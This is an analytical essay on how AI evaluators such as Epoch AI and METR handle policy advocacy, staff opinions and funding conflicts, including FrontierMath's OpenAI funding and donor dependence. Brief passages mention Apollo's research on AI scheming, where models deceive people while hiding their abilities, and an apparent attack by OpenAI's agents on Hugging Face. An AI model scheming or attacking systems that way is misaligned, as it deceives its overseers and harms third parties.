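In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. described four ways experts can deal with policy. A pure scientist publishes findings and takes no interest in how people use them. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate uses knowledge to narrow the choice to a favored option. An honest broker sets out the whole range of options and their consequences so that people can choose by their own values. In Pielke's example, an advocate recommends a particular restaurant to a visitor looking for somewhere to eat, while an honest broker hands over a guide to every restaurant in town.

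Epoch chooses projects for their bearing on important decisions, so it isn't a pure scientist. Most of the time it is a science arbiter, answering clients' questions such as how much electricity AI will need or how fast training runs are growing. When it points out the consequences of a policy, it does part of an honest broker's job. A full honest broker would have told the legislature about the revenue test as well as the higher threshold, and would have included options for people who want a broad rule. Epoch is unusually well placed to do this, because its staff disagree about whether AI progress is good, and Pielke thinks groups with varied views make better honest brokers than individuals do.

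METR changes role with the task. It acted as a science arbiter when it told the senators what OpenAI's agents had done, and when it answered OpenAI's agreed list of questions about the same attack. In March 2025 it was an issue advocate, since it picked four actions out of everything the government might do. Pielke's scheme allows issue advocacy. He objects to stealth advocates, who present a political preference as if science had dictated it. METR labeled its recommendations as recommendations, though the evidence it offered for them was imprecise in places, such as where it left out the word "software".

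Epoch is more exposed to stealth advocacy because it never recommends anything and so has no obvious place to state preferences. Any preferences its staff have may instead influence which conditional claims it publishes or which costs it estimates, where readers would have less reason to look for them.

The nearest large-scale precedent for Epoch's rule is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. It aims for reports that are "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". In 2018 the panel reported that, in scenarios that keep warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050. This has the same form as Epoch's sentence about thresholds. Governments had chosen the goal and had asked for the report when they adopted the Paris Agreement, and the panel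 told them what meeting the goal would require.

Campaigners soon turned the finding into a claim that the world had twelve years left to save itself, which the panel had not written. Careful conditional wording doesn't control how people use a finding, and METR's caveats didn't either. Governments approve the panel's summaries line by line, and countries with opposing interests have to accept the same wording, which makes one-sided conditions harder to slip in. Epoch lacks that protection and has only its own reviewers. METR's responses to consultations would fall outside the panel's rule, though its account of the Hugging Face attack would fit within it.

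### The case for abstaining

An organization that recommends no policies can hope that everyone will listen to it. A senator who distrusts regulation can use Epoch's count of developers without worrying that it came from people who wanted the rule. This hope is reasonable, but the Senate hearing supports it only weakly. Josh Hawley, the Republican who chairs the subcommittee, invited METR despite its policy record, and also invited Hobbhahn and Kokotajlo, who wanted far more, so advocacy didn't prevent an invitation. But Hawley already favored regulation, against much of his party and the White House, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) explains. His invitations are therefore little evidence of whether opponents of regulation would listen to its advocates.

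Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, describes some of the opponents' objections. Some White House officials and AI executives consider existing evaluators too close to the leading AI companies, and critics have also singled out people at METR for ties to effective altruism. These complaints are about METR's people and their connections, so METR would not answer them by ceasing to make policy recommendations. Experiments on how taking positions affects experts' credibility are also relevant, but this one dispute suggests that silence on policy builds less trust than its defenders expect.

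A better reason for abstaining is that evaluators mostly don't know which policy is best. At the hearing, Gary Peters, a Democrat, worried that slowing down AI would put the United States at a disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Joni Ernst, a Republican, was sure that China wouldn't pause. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that China's government, which restricts the internet so heavily, would let AI agents run loose. METR can't measure how China would respond or whether the United States would fall behind, and its time horizon estimates wouldn't help. Yet anyone who recommends that the government review large training runs in advance has either taken a position on these questions or assumed that they don't matter much.

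Other people can also draw policy conclusions from an evaluator's findings, and may do it better. In September 2026 Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena of the Institute for Law & AI used METR's findings on the Hugging Face attack to argue for a federal agency that investigates AI incidents. Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'* reports their reasoning that investigators can compel evidence after a plane crash, whereas the only people who had examined this attack did so with OpenAI's consent. They proposed an agency like the National Transportation Safety Board, with subpoena powers, clear triggers for opening a case, and protection for confidential information. Lawyers have an advantage over evaluators on these legal design questions.

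This division of labor needs evidence that outsiders can use. In the personal essay on transparency, Cotra argues that outside scientists should be able to read an evaluator's report and form their own views, which would also let them see which evaluators are competent. The same goes for lawyers and legislators. Cotra thinks the world will probably need safety standards enforced across the whole industry, but that nobody yet has enough evidence to write them. On that view, an evaluator's most useful contribution to policy for now is more evidence.

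### The case for speaking

An engineer who finds a dangerous crack in a bridge should report its length and also recommend closing the bridge, even though the closure will cost people money and the engineer knows nothing about traffic. This duty to warn seems to grow with how much the expert knows that others can't find out, which makes it heavier for METR than for Epoch. METR's staff have read internal transcripts and unpublished risk reports, so the public can't work out what should follow from them. Epoch works mainly with information that other people can gather and interpret, so its findings rarely oblige it to recommend a policy.

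If METR and Epoch both kept to the facts, Congress would still get plenty of policy advice, but much of it would come from the companies it was thinking of regulating, which have a stake in the answer. An OpenAI spokesperson told Roll Call that the company had held dozens of meetings with members of Congress in recent weeks. The day before the hearing, AI executives met President Trump, and the White House announced that they had signed a voluntary commitment to certain safety values. At the hearing, Hawley complained that the companies wanted to write all the regulations themselves.

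This argument is strongest for disclosure. Andy Kim, the subcommittee's senior Democrat, was concerned that many AI incidents may never become public. Evaluators know better than almost anyone which facts are missing, because they have to work without them. A rule requiring companies to report incidents would also be useful to people with opposite views on AI, since the reports could show that the dangers are greater or smaller than most people think.

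The case for recommending policy is much weaker for substantive rules, because those decisions need more than an evaluator's knowledge. An organization like METR would be sensible to make recommendations freely on method, to make them on disclosure while admitting that it benefits from disclosure, and to hold back on substantive rules unless it has seen a danger that others can't. METR mostly behaves this way. The main exceptions are its responsible scaling policies and parts of the March 2025 reply, and in both it tied the strongest measures to evidence that didn't yet exist.

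Apollo is a hard case for that policy because Hobbhahn recommended a duty to admit embedded evaluators, which is partly a matter of method and partly one of substance. Apollo may know from its own work that testing a finished model misses too much. If so, keeping quiet about the remedy would have withheld something that only a handful of people could have told Congress. But a legislator cannot easily distinguish that kind of knowledge from an evaluator's wish for more access.

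### How each choice goes wrong

When a neutral organization starts to lean, its individual findings will still be correct, but its choice of which effects to estimate can show the bias. If Epoch published ten analyses of proposed rules and every one estimated the cost to developers, while none estimated the harm the rule might prevent, it would be helping one side without having recommended anything. Repeatedly publishing reports just before votes that one side wants to win can also be a sign of bias. Outsiders can easily check for both patterns because Epoch publishes most of its work, though they can't see its confidential work for governments.

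An organization that recommends policy has gone wrong if its advice stops depending on its measurements. METR tied its proposals to test results, so its critics can ask what result would make it withdraw one. It would be a good sign if METR someday told a government that a rule it had once proposed was no longer worth the burden. Another warning sign is when a letter to officials has different caveats from the research paper it discusses, as happened with METR's reply to the White House. Anyone can check for this by comparing the two documents, and METR could do so before sending its next letter.

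## What staff may say and do

Epoch AI bars itself from making policy recommendations but encourages its employees to offer their personal opinions. METR also separates individual views from its own when it publishes a researcher's note without endorsing every view in it, or when an employee writes an essay in a personal capacity.

People who study AI will have opinions about it, and banning them from stating those opinions would only hide them. Many newspapers bar reporters from campaigning on subjects they cover, which leaves readers to guess at the reporters' views. If staff can speak openly, the public also hears from people who know a great deal about AI. But an open policy protects the institution only if listeners distinguish an employee's views from the employer's, and they often have little reason to do so.

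### Mechanize

On 17 April 2025, Tamay Besiroglu, Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil announced a startup called Mechanize. They argued that AI models were too unreliable, and too poor at carrying out long plans, to do most jobs. Mechanize would build simulated workplaces, benchmarks and training data to fix this, with the eventual aim of automating the whole economy. All three founders came from Epoch AI, where Besiroglu was a co-founder and associate director. According to Epoch AI, three employees besides Besiroglu left for Mechanize.

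The reaction to the startup was hostile. TechCrunch's *Famed AI researcher launches controversial startup to replace all human workers everywhere* (2025) describes complaints about its mission and the damage to Epoch's reputation. An Epoch director posted, "Yay just what I wanted for my bday: a comms crisis." Dyos's Fortune article, *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (2025), also covered the criticism and called Epoch an AI governance institution. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *You Better Mechanize*, called Epoch an AI safety organization and described the new company as a pivot.

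Much of the anger came from people who had thought of Epoch as part of their own movement. One effective altruist feared a repeat of Anthropic, which this critic saw as a company started by people with ties to the movement that ended up making AI more capable rather than protecting humanity. A commenter in the same circles replied that nobody should have been very surprised. The commenter quoted an earlier post by someone at Epoch who supported faster AI development on balance, "so we can benefit earlier from it", and worried more about concentration of power than about a violent AI takeover. On this view, effective altruists had wrongly assumed that an organization working near AI safety must share the field's goals, and funders should have looked at the whole organization instead of only the proposal.

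The commenter's explanation fits what Epoch says about itself, but Epoch and its critics share the blame for the misunderstanding. In 2022 Epoch presented its work as useful for alignment and governance, and its first large grant came from a funder that wanted to reduce AI risk. If Epoch had stated its neutrality as plainly then as it did in 2025, fewer people would have felt betrayed.

Epoch replied about two months after the launch, when Sevilla wrote that it is "not a company incubator". He said Epoch likes having staff with different beliefs, works with them while their paths fit its mission, and then parts ways. If departing employees want to make money from work they did at Epoch, it may negotiate a deal with them at a fair price.

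This answers the claim that Epoch endorsed Mechanize. It is a weaker answer to the objection that Epoch gave the founders their reputations, since the founder TechCrunch called a "famed AI researcher" had become famous largely through Epoch. But every employer of experts, including universities and METR, helps build its staff's reputations, and the only sure way to avoid the problem would be to hire people who all agree.

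One reader objected that Epoch's work rests on the belief that people who know more about AI make better decisions. Yet three of its own staff, who were much better informed than most people, had just made what the reader considered an incredibly bad one. The objection holds only if starting Mechanize was a mistake, which the founders would deny, and three people are a very small sample for a claim about averages. Still, the case is a reminder that people with the same data can want different things, and that better data won't settle those disagreements.

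### Apollo Research

Marius Hobbhahn, another Epoch co-founder, went in nearly the opposite direction. He left to start Apollo Research, which studies scheming, where AI models knowingly deceive people to pursue their own goals while hiding their abilities and intentions. In *On Testifying on Misaligned AI in the U.S. Senate* (2026), Hobbhahn argues that AI's capabilities are growing faster than anyone's ability to align it. One of his examples is a test in which Claude had to speed up the code for training a small model. Claude made the code three times faster in May 2025 and 52 times faster in April 2026.

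Sevilla treats the two departures as the same kind of event, which is consistent. In both cases, former Epoch staff used skills and a reputation they had built there to act on their convictions. Critics who welcome Apollo but object to Mechanize are therefore objecting to what its founders believe.

The two cases together also support Epoch's claim that its staff are split. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that an organization's staff are evenly divided about AI or that 95% of them are worried about it. If one employee gives a worried talk, the probability of the second possibility rises to

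0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.5) ≈ 66%

After five worried talks by different people it is about 96%. But if the first speaker had welcomed faster AI, it would have fallen to

0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.5) ≈ 9%

One employee with an unexpected opinion is therefore much stronger evidence that an organization is divided than one employee with the expected opinion is that it isn't. Mechanize was embarrassing for Epoch, but it made the claim that Epoch's staff was split hard to doubt.

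The calculation assumes that speakers are a random sample of the staff. But journalists and politicians choose whom to invite, and people with strong views are more likely to accept. An organization with divided staff could look united if only one side gets invitations.

### METR's chief executive

In a 2025 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice group from the effective altruism movement, Beth Barnes said that getting the benefits of AI sooner isn't worth "a whole-number percent risk" of destroying human civilization. Barnes expected most of the world to agree, and warned listeners against assuming that experts had the problem under control.

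Barnes was giving a personal judgement, because how long people should wait for AI's benefits to avoid such a risk is a question of values. But the host had introduced Barnes as METR's founder and chief executive and said that METR probably had the best ways of measuring how well AI can help with AI research, so listeners would naturally take the judgement as METR's. This did little harm, because METR's mission already commits it to avoiding catastrophe. If Epoch's director had said the same thing in the same setting, Epoch's neutrality would have been much harder to believe.

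Barnes did mark one opinion as unusual, calling it "a bit of a hot take". AI companies usually test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it to the public, and Barnes thought these tests could do harm if they delayed the release. A company can withdraw a released model, unless it has let people download it, and outsiders can examine the model and raise the alarm. If the model stays inside the company, the company might use it to build a stronger one before anybody outside has seen the first. Testing is METR's speciality, so a listener could easily have taken this opinion for METR's considered position if Barnes had not called it a hot take.

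Chief executives can't always control whether their opinions stay personal. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in an essay that very powerful AI might arrive soon. In March 2025, Anthropic cited that essay in its advice to the White House and wrote that "we expect" such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* notes that an official prediction doesn't imply most employees agree with it, but still calls it reasonable to attribute this one to both the company and Amodei. An evaluator's leaders should expect their opinions to be attributed to their organization too, even if they add a disclaimer.

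### Staff forecasts

Kevin Roose visited METR for the New York Times in April 2026 and asked its researchers how likely an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, was to start that year. The article, as carried by The Star, reported answers from less than 1% to around 10%. Chris Painter, METR's president, thought the most likely route was the full automation of AI research, and said 2026 was the first year that this had felt possible within the year. The researchers also stressed that they weren't rooting for any outcome.

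This was more informative than a single official number, such as 4%, which would have hidden a tenfold disagreement among people with similar evidence. The disagreement matters in practice. If an evaluator should warn the public once the probability of danger passes 10%, the most worried person at METR was close to that threshold and the least worried was far below it.

But Roose's profile gave the forecasts without names, so nobody can check later who forecast well. Some readers will also have remembered only the 10% and taken it for METR's view. METR (2026) listed the profile under "Highlighted media" in its June progress report, which makes it harder to treat the forecasts as private remarks.

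The US Federal Reserve has a more orderly version of this practice. Four times a year it publishes every policymaker's interest-rate forecast as an anonymous dot on a chart, separately from the committee's official decision. Investors sometimes treat the middle dot as a promise, but they can see the full range of forecasts and know that the committee hasn't adopted any one of them. Epoch could similarly publish an anonymous poll of its staff on whether AI progress is good, so that outsiders could see for themselves how staff views are split.

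In one informal poll, METR's staff forecast how long its 50% time horizon would be at the end of 2026, provided METR was still reporting something similar. Twelve people gave an average probability of 68% that it would pass 16 hours, and ten people gave 29% that it would pass 32 hours. By November METR was reporting horizons of up to 27 hours. One result can't show whether the staff forecast well in general, but people can check a numerical forecast more easily than a claim that something is "plausible". An employee also guessed that around 80% of METR's staff thought artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of what people can, would probably arrive before 2030, but cautioned that the method wasn't robust. If the guess is right, METR's staff agree about timing much more than Epoch's staff agree about whether progress is good.

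METR has also published other people's forecasts. In August 2025, METR (2025) and the Forecasting Research Institute reported a pilot survey of 8 specialists in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters", people with excellent forecasting records. Respondents estimated, for example, the probability that AI progress would become more than three times faster if AI matched top human researchers on various research tasks by 2027. Publishing outside forecasts separates METR's measurements from opinions about what they imply more clearly than a disclaimer would, though METR still chose the questions.

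### The Sanders briefing

Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed legislation to pause AI development, invited his colleagues to a private, bipartisan briefing on 16 September 2026. In his letter, he wrote of the "extraordinary dangers that AI poses for humanity". Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the guests were to be Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped create modern AI; Max Tegmark, co-founder of the Future of Life Institute; and METR's Ajeya Cotra.

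After the closed briefing, Hinton warned that there was perhaps a year left to set limits, according to *Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* in HuffPost's Greek edition (Fourlis, 2026). Tegmark told Fox that lawmakers were taking the risks more seriously and called for an "FDA for AI" (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*). The announcements named Cotra as a guest, but there seems to be no public account of what Cotra said at the briefing or whether Cotra was representing METR.

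The advance coverage would not have helped a reader work this out. Curi called Cotra one of the "independent researchers" who had investigated the attack on Hugging Face, and linked to METR's report. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also used "independent researcher", while Common Dreams used "AI safety researcher". The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers* didn't mention METR, and described the three guests as having "no direct stake" in how Congress wrote the rules.

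Calling Cotra "independent" was fair in that Cotra didn't work for OpenAI. But The Next Web's readers couldn't have known that METR could gain work from its own proposals for investigating AI incidents. Two weeks later, Painter appeared before a Senate subcommittee as METR's president, and METR posted his written testimony on its website, so he was clearly representing METR.

A clear statement that Cotra was speaking personally would have solved only part of the problem. Senators had reason to listen to Cotra because of the investigation, which METR's standing with OpenAI had helped make possible. Cotra's conclusions could have been personal, but the evidence behind them would still have come through METR. The best a speaker in that position can do is rely on facts already in the published report and say clearly where the personal view begins.

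### Rules that help

Listeners can most easily separate a person's opinion from their employer's when the person is junior, the subject is outside the employer's work and the opinion doesn't depend on inside information, as when a METR engineer comments on AI art. No rule will stop listeners from associating a chief executive's opinion on AI risk with the organization.

Disclaimers work best when they are specific and part of what the speaker says, because journalists can drop a general one at the end of a biography. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project does this well in Kokotajlo (2026), *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. He says that he and his team think AI companies could automate the whole research process "any year now", then adds that his personal guess is a 50% chance by the end of 2028. Listeners can tell which claim the team shares. Speakers can also ask organizers to introduce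 them accurately, for instance as "a METR researcher speaking personally". If reporters still present a personal view as the employer's, the employer can publish a correction.

When staff sign their work, readers can compare what they write for their employer with what they write for themselves. Readers could compare the official report on the Hugging Face attack with a more alarming personal essay by one of the people who wrote it because both were signed. Signing also makes individuals easier to attack, and critics have already singled out METR staff for their past affiliations.

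Recusal matters most when employees are about to leave. In March 2025, a month before Mechanize launched, Epoch published GATE, a model of how AI automation could affect economic growth. All three of Mechanize's founders co-authored it. I know of no evidence that their plans affected the model.

A reader who learned of the startup in April could still reasonably wonder whether it had influenced the forecast, since a forecast of large gains from automation would help a company that sells automation. Epoch's published reply covers payment for work done there but not this possible conflict of interest. A sensible rule would require staff to tell the director once they start talking to investors or a new employer, and to step back from any project whose results could affect the new venture. Epoch could then disclose this when it published the results.

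Some people resign so that they can speak freely. Kokotajlo told the senators that he had left OpenAI partly to talk more freely about the industry, and Hinton left Google in 2023 for a similar reason. Resigning frees people from their employer's control over what they say, but it also ends their access to new inside information, which is a serious loss for someone whose value to the public depends on that access. It also doesn't fully separate the person's name from the organization's. People still complained to Epoch after Besiroglu had left to run Mechanize.

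## Whose money to accept

OpenAI paid for Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, and Epoch kept this from the public for about six weeks after announcing the benchmark. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems didn't know either. Tamay Besiroglu apologized for how Epoch had handled the funding, three months before he left to start Mechanize.

### FrontierMath

Hard, original mathematics problems are expensive because experts have to write each one. The technology investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark. According to Epoch's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then approached several possible funders before settling on OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise. OpenAI commissioned and owned 300 problems, and it could see the solutions to all but 50, which Epoch would withhold. Epoch could test any company's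 models on the problems and publish the scores, but it needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.

Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI in public. It asked before announcing the benchmark in November 2024, but OpenAI agreed only shortly before unveiling its o3 model on 20 December. Meyer (2025) reported in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’* that o3 scored just over 25%, while models such as GPT-4 and Gemini had scored less than 2%. The fifth version of the FrontierMath paper, also released on 20 December, was the first to acknowledge OpenAI's support.

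In January 2025 a contractor who had worked on the benchmark complained in a LessWrong post, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*. Contributors had signed confidentiality agreements and kept the problems out of emails and online editors. The contractor believed most of them thought only Epoch would run the benchmark, and argued that they should have been told before agreeing to take part that their work might help a company build stronger AI.

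Besiroglu apologized in the comments and wrote that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who was paying. Epoch later said the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was the sponsor, and Besiroglu acknowledged that some of them had heard this. Both accounts can be true if the contract barred Epoch only from naming OpenAI. In that case, Epoch could have told every contributor that an AI company was paying without breaking the contract.

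The arrangement also made o3's score harder to trust. Besiroglu said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train its models on the problems. A reader told Epoch to get the promise in writing, but a contributor doubted this would help much, since nobody could easily check it and developers sometimes train on test questions without noticing. The AI critic Gary Marcus told Fortune that OpenAI had staged the o3 presentation to make o3 look closer to human-level AI than it was.

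OpenAI could also benefit without training on any of the problems. Because it could run the benchmark whenever it liked, it could test dozens of experimental models and keep whatever changes raised the score, while a company that had to send each finished model to Epoch would learn only how that model did. Only OpenAI had this advantage, so its scores were not fully comparable with its competitors' even if it kept its promise.

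The 50 withheld solutions were meant to reassure people. Besiroglu wrote as though this set already existed, but Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote on Reddit that Epoch was still developing it. The economist Paul Romer, in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, called the messaging muddled and pointed out that OpenAI would still receive the problems. Glazer, however, had promised a test on problems OpenAI had never seen. A company that has the questions can hire mathematicians to answer them, so withholding the solutions guards against copying them but not against preparing for the test.

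Glazer personally thought OpenAI's score was genuine, but said Epoch couldn't vouch for it until it had run its own test. When OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch tested it and got about 10%. The lower score doesn't prove that OpenAI cheated, because the released model differed from the one shown in December, OpenAI may have used more computing power per answer, and the set of problems had changed. But Epoch published a score far below the one its client had advertised, which is good evidence that OpenAI hadn't bought the result.

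Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they take part, and to announce sponsors without being asked. Its results page, *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, now discloses that OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it. Under this promise, a company can still pay for exclusive access as long as Epoch discloses it. Readers can then discount that company's scores, but they can't tell by how much. Giving every company the same access, or none, would solve this, but companies might then be less willing to pay.

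OpenAI's payment was probably a small part of Epoch's income. A commenter on the LessWrong post estimated that the benchmark cost between $400,000 and $2 million, assuming it had about 1,000 problems, more than three times as many as OpenAI commissioned. By the end of 2024, Epoch's listed donors had given about $13.4 million. Even if OpenAI paid $2 million, that would be only about 13% of the total from OpenAI and those donors. The damage came from the secrecy and the data access in the contract, and a limit on the share of income from AI companies would not have prevented either.

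### Epoch's donors and clients

Epoch AI lists every donation of $70,000 or more. Coefficient Giving, the largest safety philanthropy, has made nine of them since June 2022, worth $47,845,707. All other donations with stated amounts come to $2,211,000. Coefficient Giving's share is therefore

47,845,707 ÷ (47,845,707 + 2,211,000) ≈ 95.6%

Nearly half of Coefficient Giving's money to Epoch came in a single grant of $22.7 million in October 2026. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gave $600,000, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Tallinn backs, gave another $646,000. These three donors account for 98% of the listed money. The list leaves out smaller gifts, the amount Schmidt Sciences paid for a pilot of a FrontierMath section on unsolved problems, and how much clients paid. If clients had paid $10 million in all, Coefficient Giving would still have supplied about 80% of Epoch's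 income.

Epoch's main commercial and government work is as follows. It may leave out engagements worth less than $30,000.

| Client | Work |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | FrontierMath (2024–25); a data audit of FrontierMath and a verifier for its unsolved problems (2026) |
| Google DeepMind | A joint report (2024–25); model evaluations (2025); a test of its "AI co-mathematician" (2026) |
| xAI | Model evaluations (2025) |
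| Anthropic | A small pilot for a new benchmark (2024) |
| Blitzy, an AI coding company | Software engineering evaluations (2025) |
| Bridgewater Associates' AIA Labs, part of a hedge fund | Consultations (2025–26) |
| Sequoia Capital Global Equities | Research on how reinforcement learning scales (2025) |
| EU AI Office | Technical consultations (2026) |
| UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology | Consultations (2024–25) |
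| Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a UK government funder | Data on generations of AI chips (2025) |

Epoch expects editorial independence in this work and promises to disclose industry sponsors. It puts any profit back into its mission, mainly to pay for public research. The weak point is unpublished work, because editorial independence can't reassure readers about a briefing they will never see.

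An AI company whose model Epoch tests would like a high score, while a hedge fund has good reason to want an accurate forecast, because it loses money if it acts on a flattering one. The problem with taking investors' money is more that they might get information before others do.

Dependence on Coefficient Giving raises a different question, because it donates partly to reduce severe risks from AI, while Epoch says it is neutral about AI progress. Coefficient Giving probably doesn't require Epoch's people to share its worries, since it didn't cut its support after Mechanize and made its biggest grant to Epoch a year and a half later. It may well value Epoch's neutrality, because people who don't trust safety campaigners may still use Epoch's data.

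A donor can also influence an organization by choosing what to pay for. In March 2026 Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $2.74 million for a public tracker of data centers. The tracker's figures could be accurate and useful to opponents of AI regulation too, but a subject that no large donor cared about would have had to wait. If Epoch's published work drifted toward the topics of its earmarked grants, readers could see this in its list of publications long before any individual figure looked biased.

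Depending on one donor can also make an organization's income unstable. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a critical essay from 2026, gives the example of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory whose reported revenue fell from about $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024, when it spent $2.9 million. The essay traces about $25 million of Redwood's past funding to Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called. The figures may exaggerate the fall, because American charities often record a multi-year grant as revenue in the first year. But Redwood still had to live on its savings until it received another large grant.

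Epoch also invests part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks, within a diversified portfolio. It reasons that these will gain value if AI advances quickly, which is also when its work will matter most. This is a sensible hedge for a research group whose workload depends on AI, but it is awkward for one that publishes data on chips, data centers and AI spending. Epoch knows its findings before investors do, and good news about the industry raises the value of its holdings. Epoch's funders page doesn't list the size of the holding or the companies. Epoch could easily publish both and bar trades shortly before a major release.

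### METR's rules

METR takes no money from AI companies. It describes itself as funded by donations, except for a small share of its income from a contract to help the European AI Office assess loss-of-control risks. Its donors include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It also receives money from pooled funds such as Longview Philanthropy's, in which a manager combines many people's gifts and decides who gets them.

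METR's first large grant came through the Audacious Project, which brings wealthy donors together and is housed at the conference organization TED. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* put METR's share at about $17 million of the roughly $38 million raised for a joint project with RAND, a policy research institute. This share was about twice what METR spent in 2024.

Its income has since grown much faster. On 14 August 2026, METR announced that it had received about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, for work such as tracking recursive self-improvement and investigating incidents. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) had suggested a much smaller sum, around $5 million in 2026 for each of its three main lines of research. The committed money may arrive over several years, so METR won't necessarily spend it quickly. METR names many of its donors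 but, unlike Epoch, doesn't list what each one gave, so outsiders can't tell whether it also depends heavily on a single donor.

METR's list of donors does not include Coefficient Giving, but it ends by mentioning "many others", so a direct grant is still possible. Coefficient Giving's public database of grants is a better place to check. Critics who link the two mostly point to 2022, when METR was still a team inside the Alignment Research Center. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* says METR's predecessor received about $1.5 million that year from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). The money went to the Center, which also did research of its own, so it shows an early indirect tie and not a grant to METR as it now exists. Money from Coefficient Giving could also reach METR through other funds, and readers couldn't detect that from METR's list.

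METR has also changed its policy on donations from people who work at AI companies. It was once open to such donations, as long as none came from senior decision-makers and the total was less than half its funding. METR now says it "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". The old limit would have allowed nearly $35 million of the $71 million to come from employees of the companies METR assesses.

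Refusing this money means turning away some of the donors most worried about AI, because they work at AI companies. METR also competes with those companies for staff, and an evaluator that can't pay enough to hire people who understand how companies train their models will do worse evaluations, however independent it is. METR's recent fundraising suggests that it can now afford the stricter rule, but a smaller evaluator might not be able to.

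METR says in a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy that it will reduce conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports on companies. Some conflicts come from staff members' earlier jobs. Beth Barnes held shares in OpenAI from working there, and sold them all to reduce any real or apparent conflict with METR's work. The sale took some time, Barnes explained, because OpenAI allowed sales only occasionally and wouldn't let Barnes donate the shares. In September 2021, before all the shares were sold, Barnes made a legally binding pledge to give away 80% of any OpenAI equity.

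Barnes had also signed an agreement with OpenAI that included a promise not to disparage the company. OpenAI later emailed to say it would release Barnes from that promise, but the email's legal status was unclear. Barnes couldn't recall ever holding back for fear of a financial penalty, and had assumed the promise didn't cover reasonable, factual criticism. It is easier to sell shares than to get out of such a promise, and a reader of METR's reports on OpenAI would want to know about both.

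### Holden Karnofsky

Holden Karnofsky's ties were closer. He co-founded Open Philanthropy, was its director of AI strategy, and advised METR without pay. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. METR now lists him as a former advisor with no current affiliation. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, he joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025.

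One person therefore had links to the largest safety philanthropy, an evaluator and a company that the evaluator assessed. No public evidence shows that these links affected a METR result, and *Who Funds the Watchdogs* found no evidence that Karnofsky's job at Anthropic influenced Coefficient Giving's grants. It also says that no mechanism exists to prevent such influence, but gives no sign of having examined Coefficient Giving's internal rules.

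METR was right to disclose the marriage and the shares, but most readers of a report on Claude won't look up an advisor's profile to find the disclosure. METR's current policy of disclosing unresolved conflicts in the reports themselves is better. An advisor whose household owns shares in a company should also have no part in assessing that company, because readers don't see the advice and so can't judge how much to discount it.

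### Free credits and fees

METR refuses cash from AI companies but uses large amounts of free tokens, the units in which companies charge for using their models. It uses them for evaluations, where a company's permission matters more than the price, but also for general research and engineering, which makes them a subsidy. METR doesn't state their value, but computing can be a substantial expense. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving gave Epoch $600,000 for its computing budget alone.

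Free credits are less worrying than cash in some ways. METR can't pay salaries with them, and it could replace them with its own money if it had to, particularly since August 2026. But a company can stop providing credits at any time, and an evaluator whose engineers rely on free use of a model would notice the loss. METR could make its dependence on the credits easier to judge by publishing what they would have cost at list prices.

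AVERI, an institute that audits AI companies, has nearly the same policy. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that AVERI refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives but accepts credits from six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Asked on X whether DeepMind had paid for an audit, AVERI's Miles Brundage answered that AVERI had taken no compensation for the work.

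Apollo Research disagrees about payment. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) supports an evaluation field modeled on larger, established industries. Apollo asks companies for a fair market price, never lets its pay depend on the results, and keeps staff with a financial interest out of the relevant work. Under this arrangement, donors don't have to subsidize rich companies, and more evaluators could make a living.

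Credit rating agencies show how taking money from the companies being evaluated can go wrong. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies to rate the securities they were selling. Banks could press for good ratings without explicitly paying for them, by taking their next deal to a more generous agency. Banning pay that depends on results doesn't remove this pressure, since an evaluator known for harshness can lose the next contract. A company that keeps changing evaluators until one approves of its models would be an obvious warning sign.

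Brundage has raised the possibility of pooled industry funding for audits. If all the companies paid into one fund and someone independent of them chose the evaluators, a company couldn't punish a harsh evaluator by hiring another. The fund would still need rules about who runs it, because companies that can appoint its managers could regain control over who evaluates them.

METR's refusal of payment remains the safer choice for judging danger, because a wrong verdict could do great harm and outsiders often can't check the evidence. Epoch's willingness to sell its work is easier to defend when others can measure the same thing. Its FrontierMath contract was hard to defend because only one company could see most of the private test.

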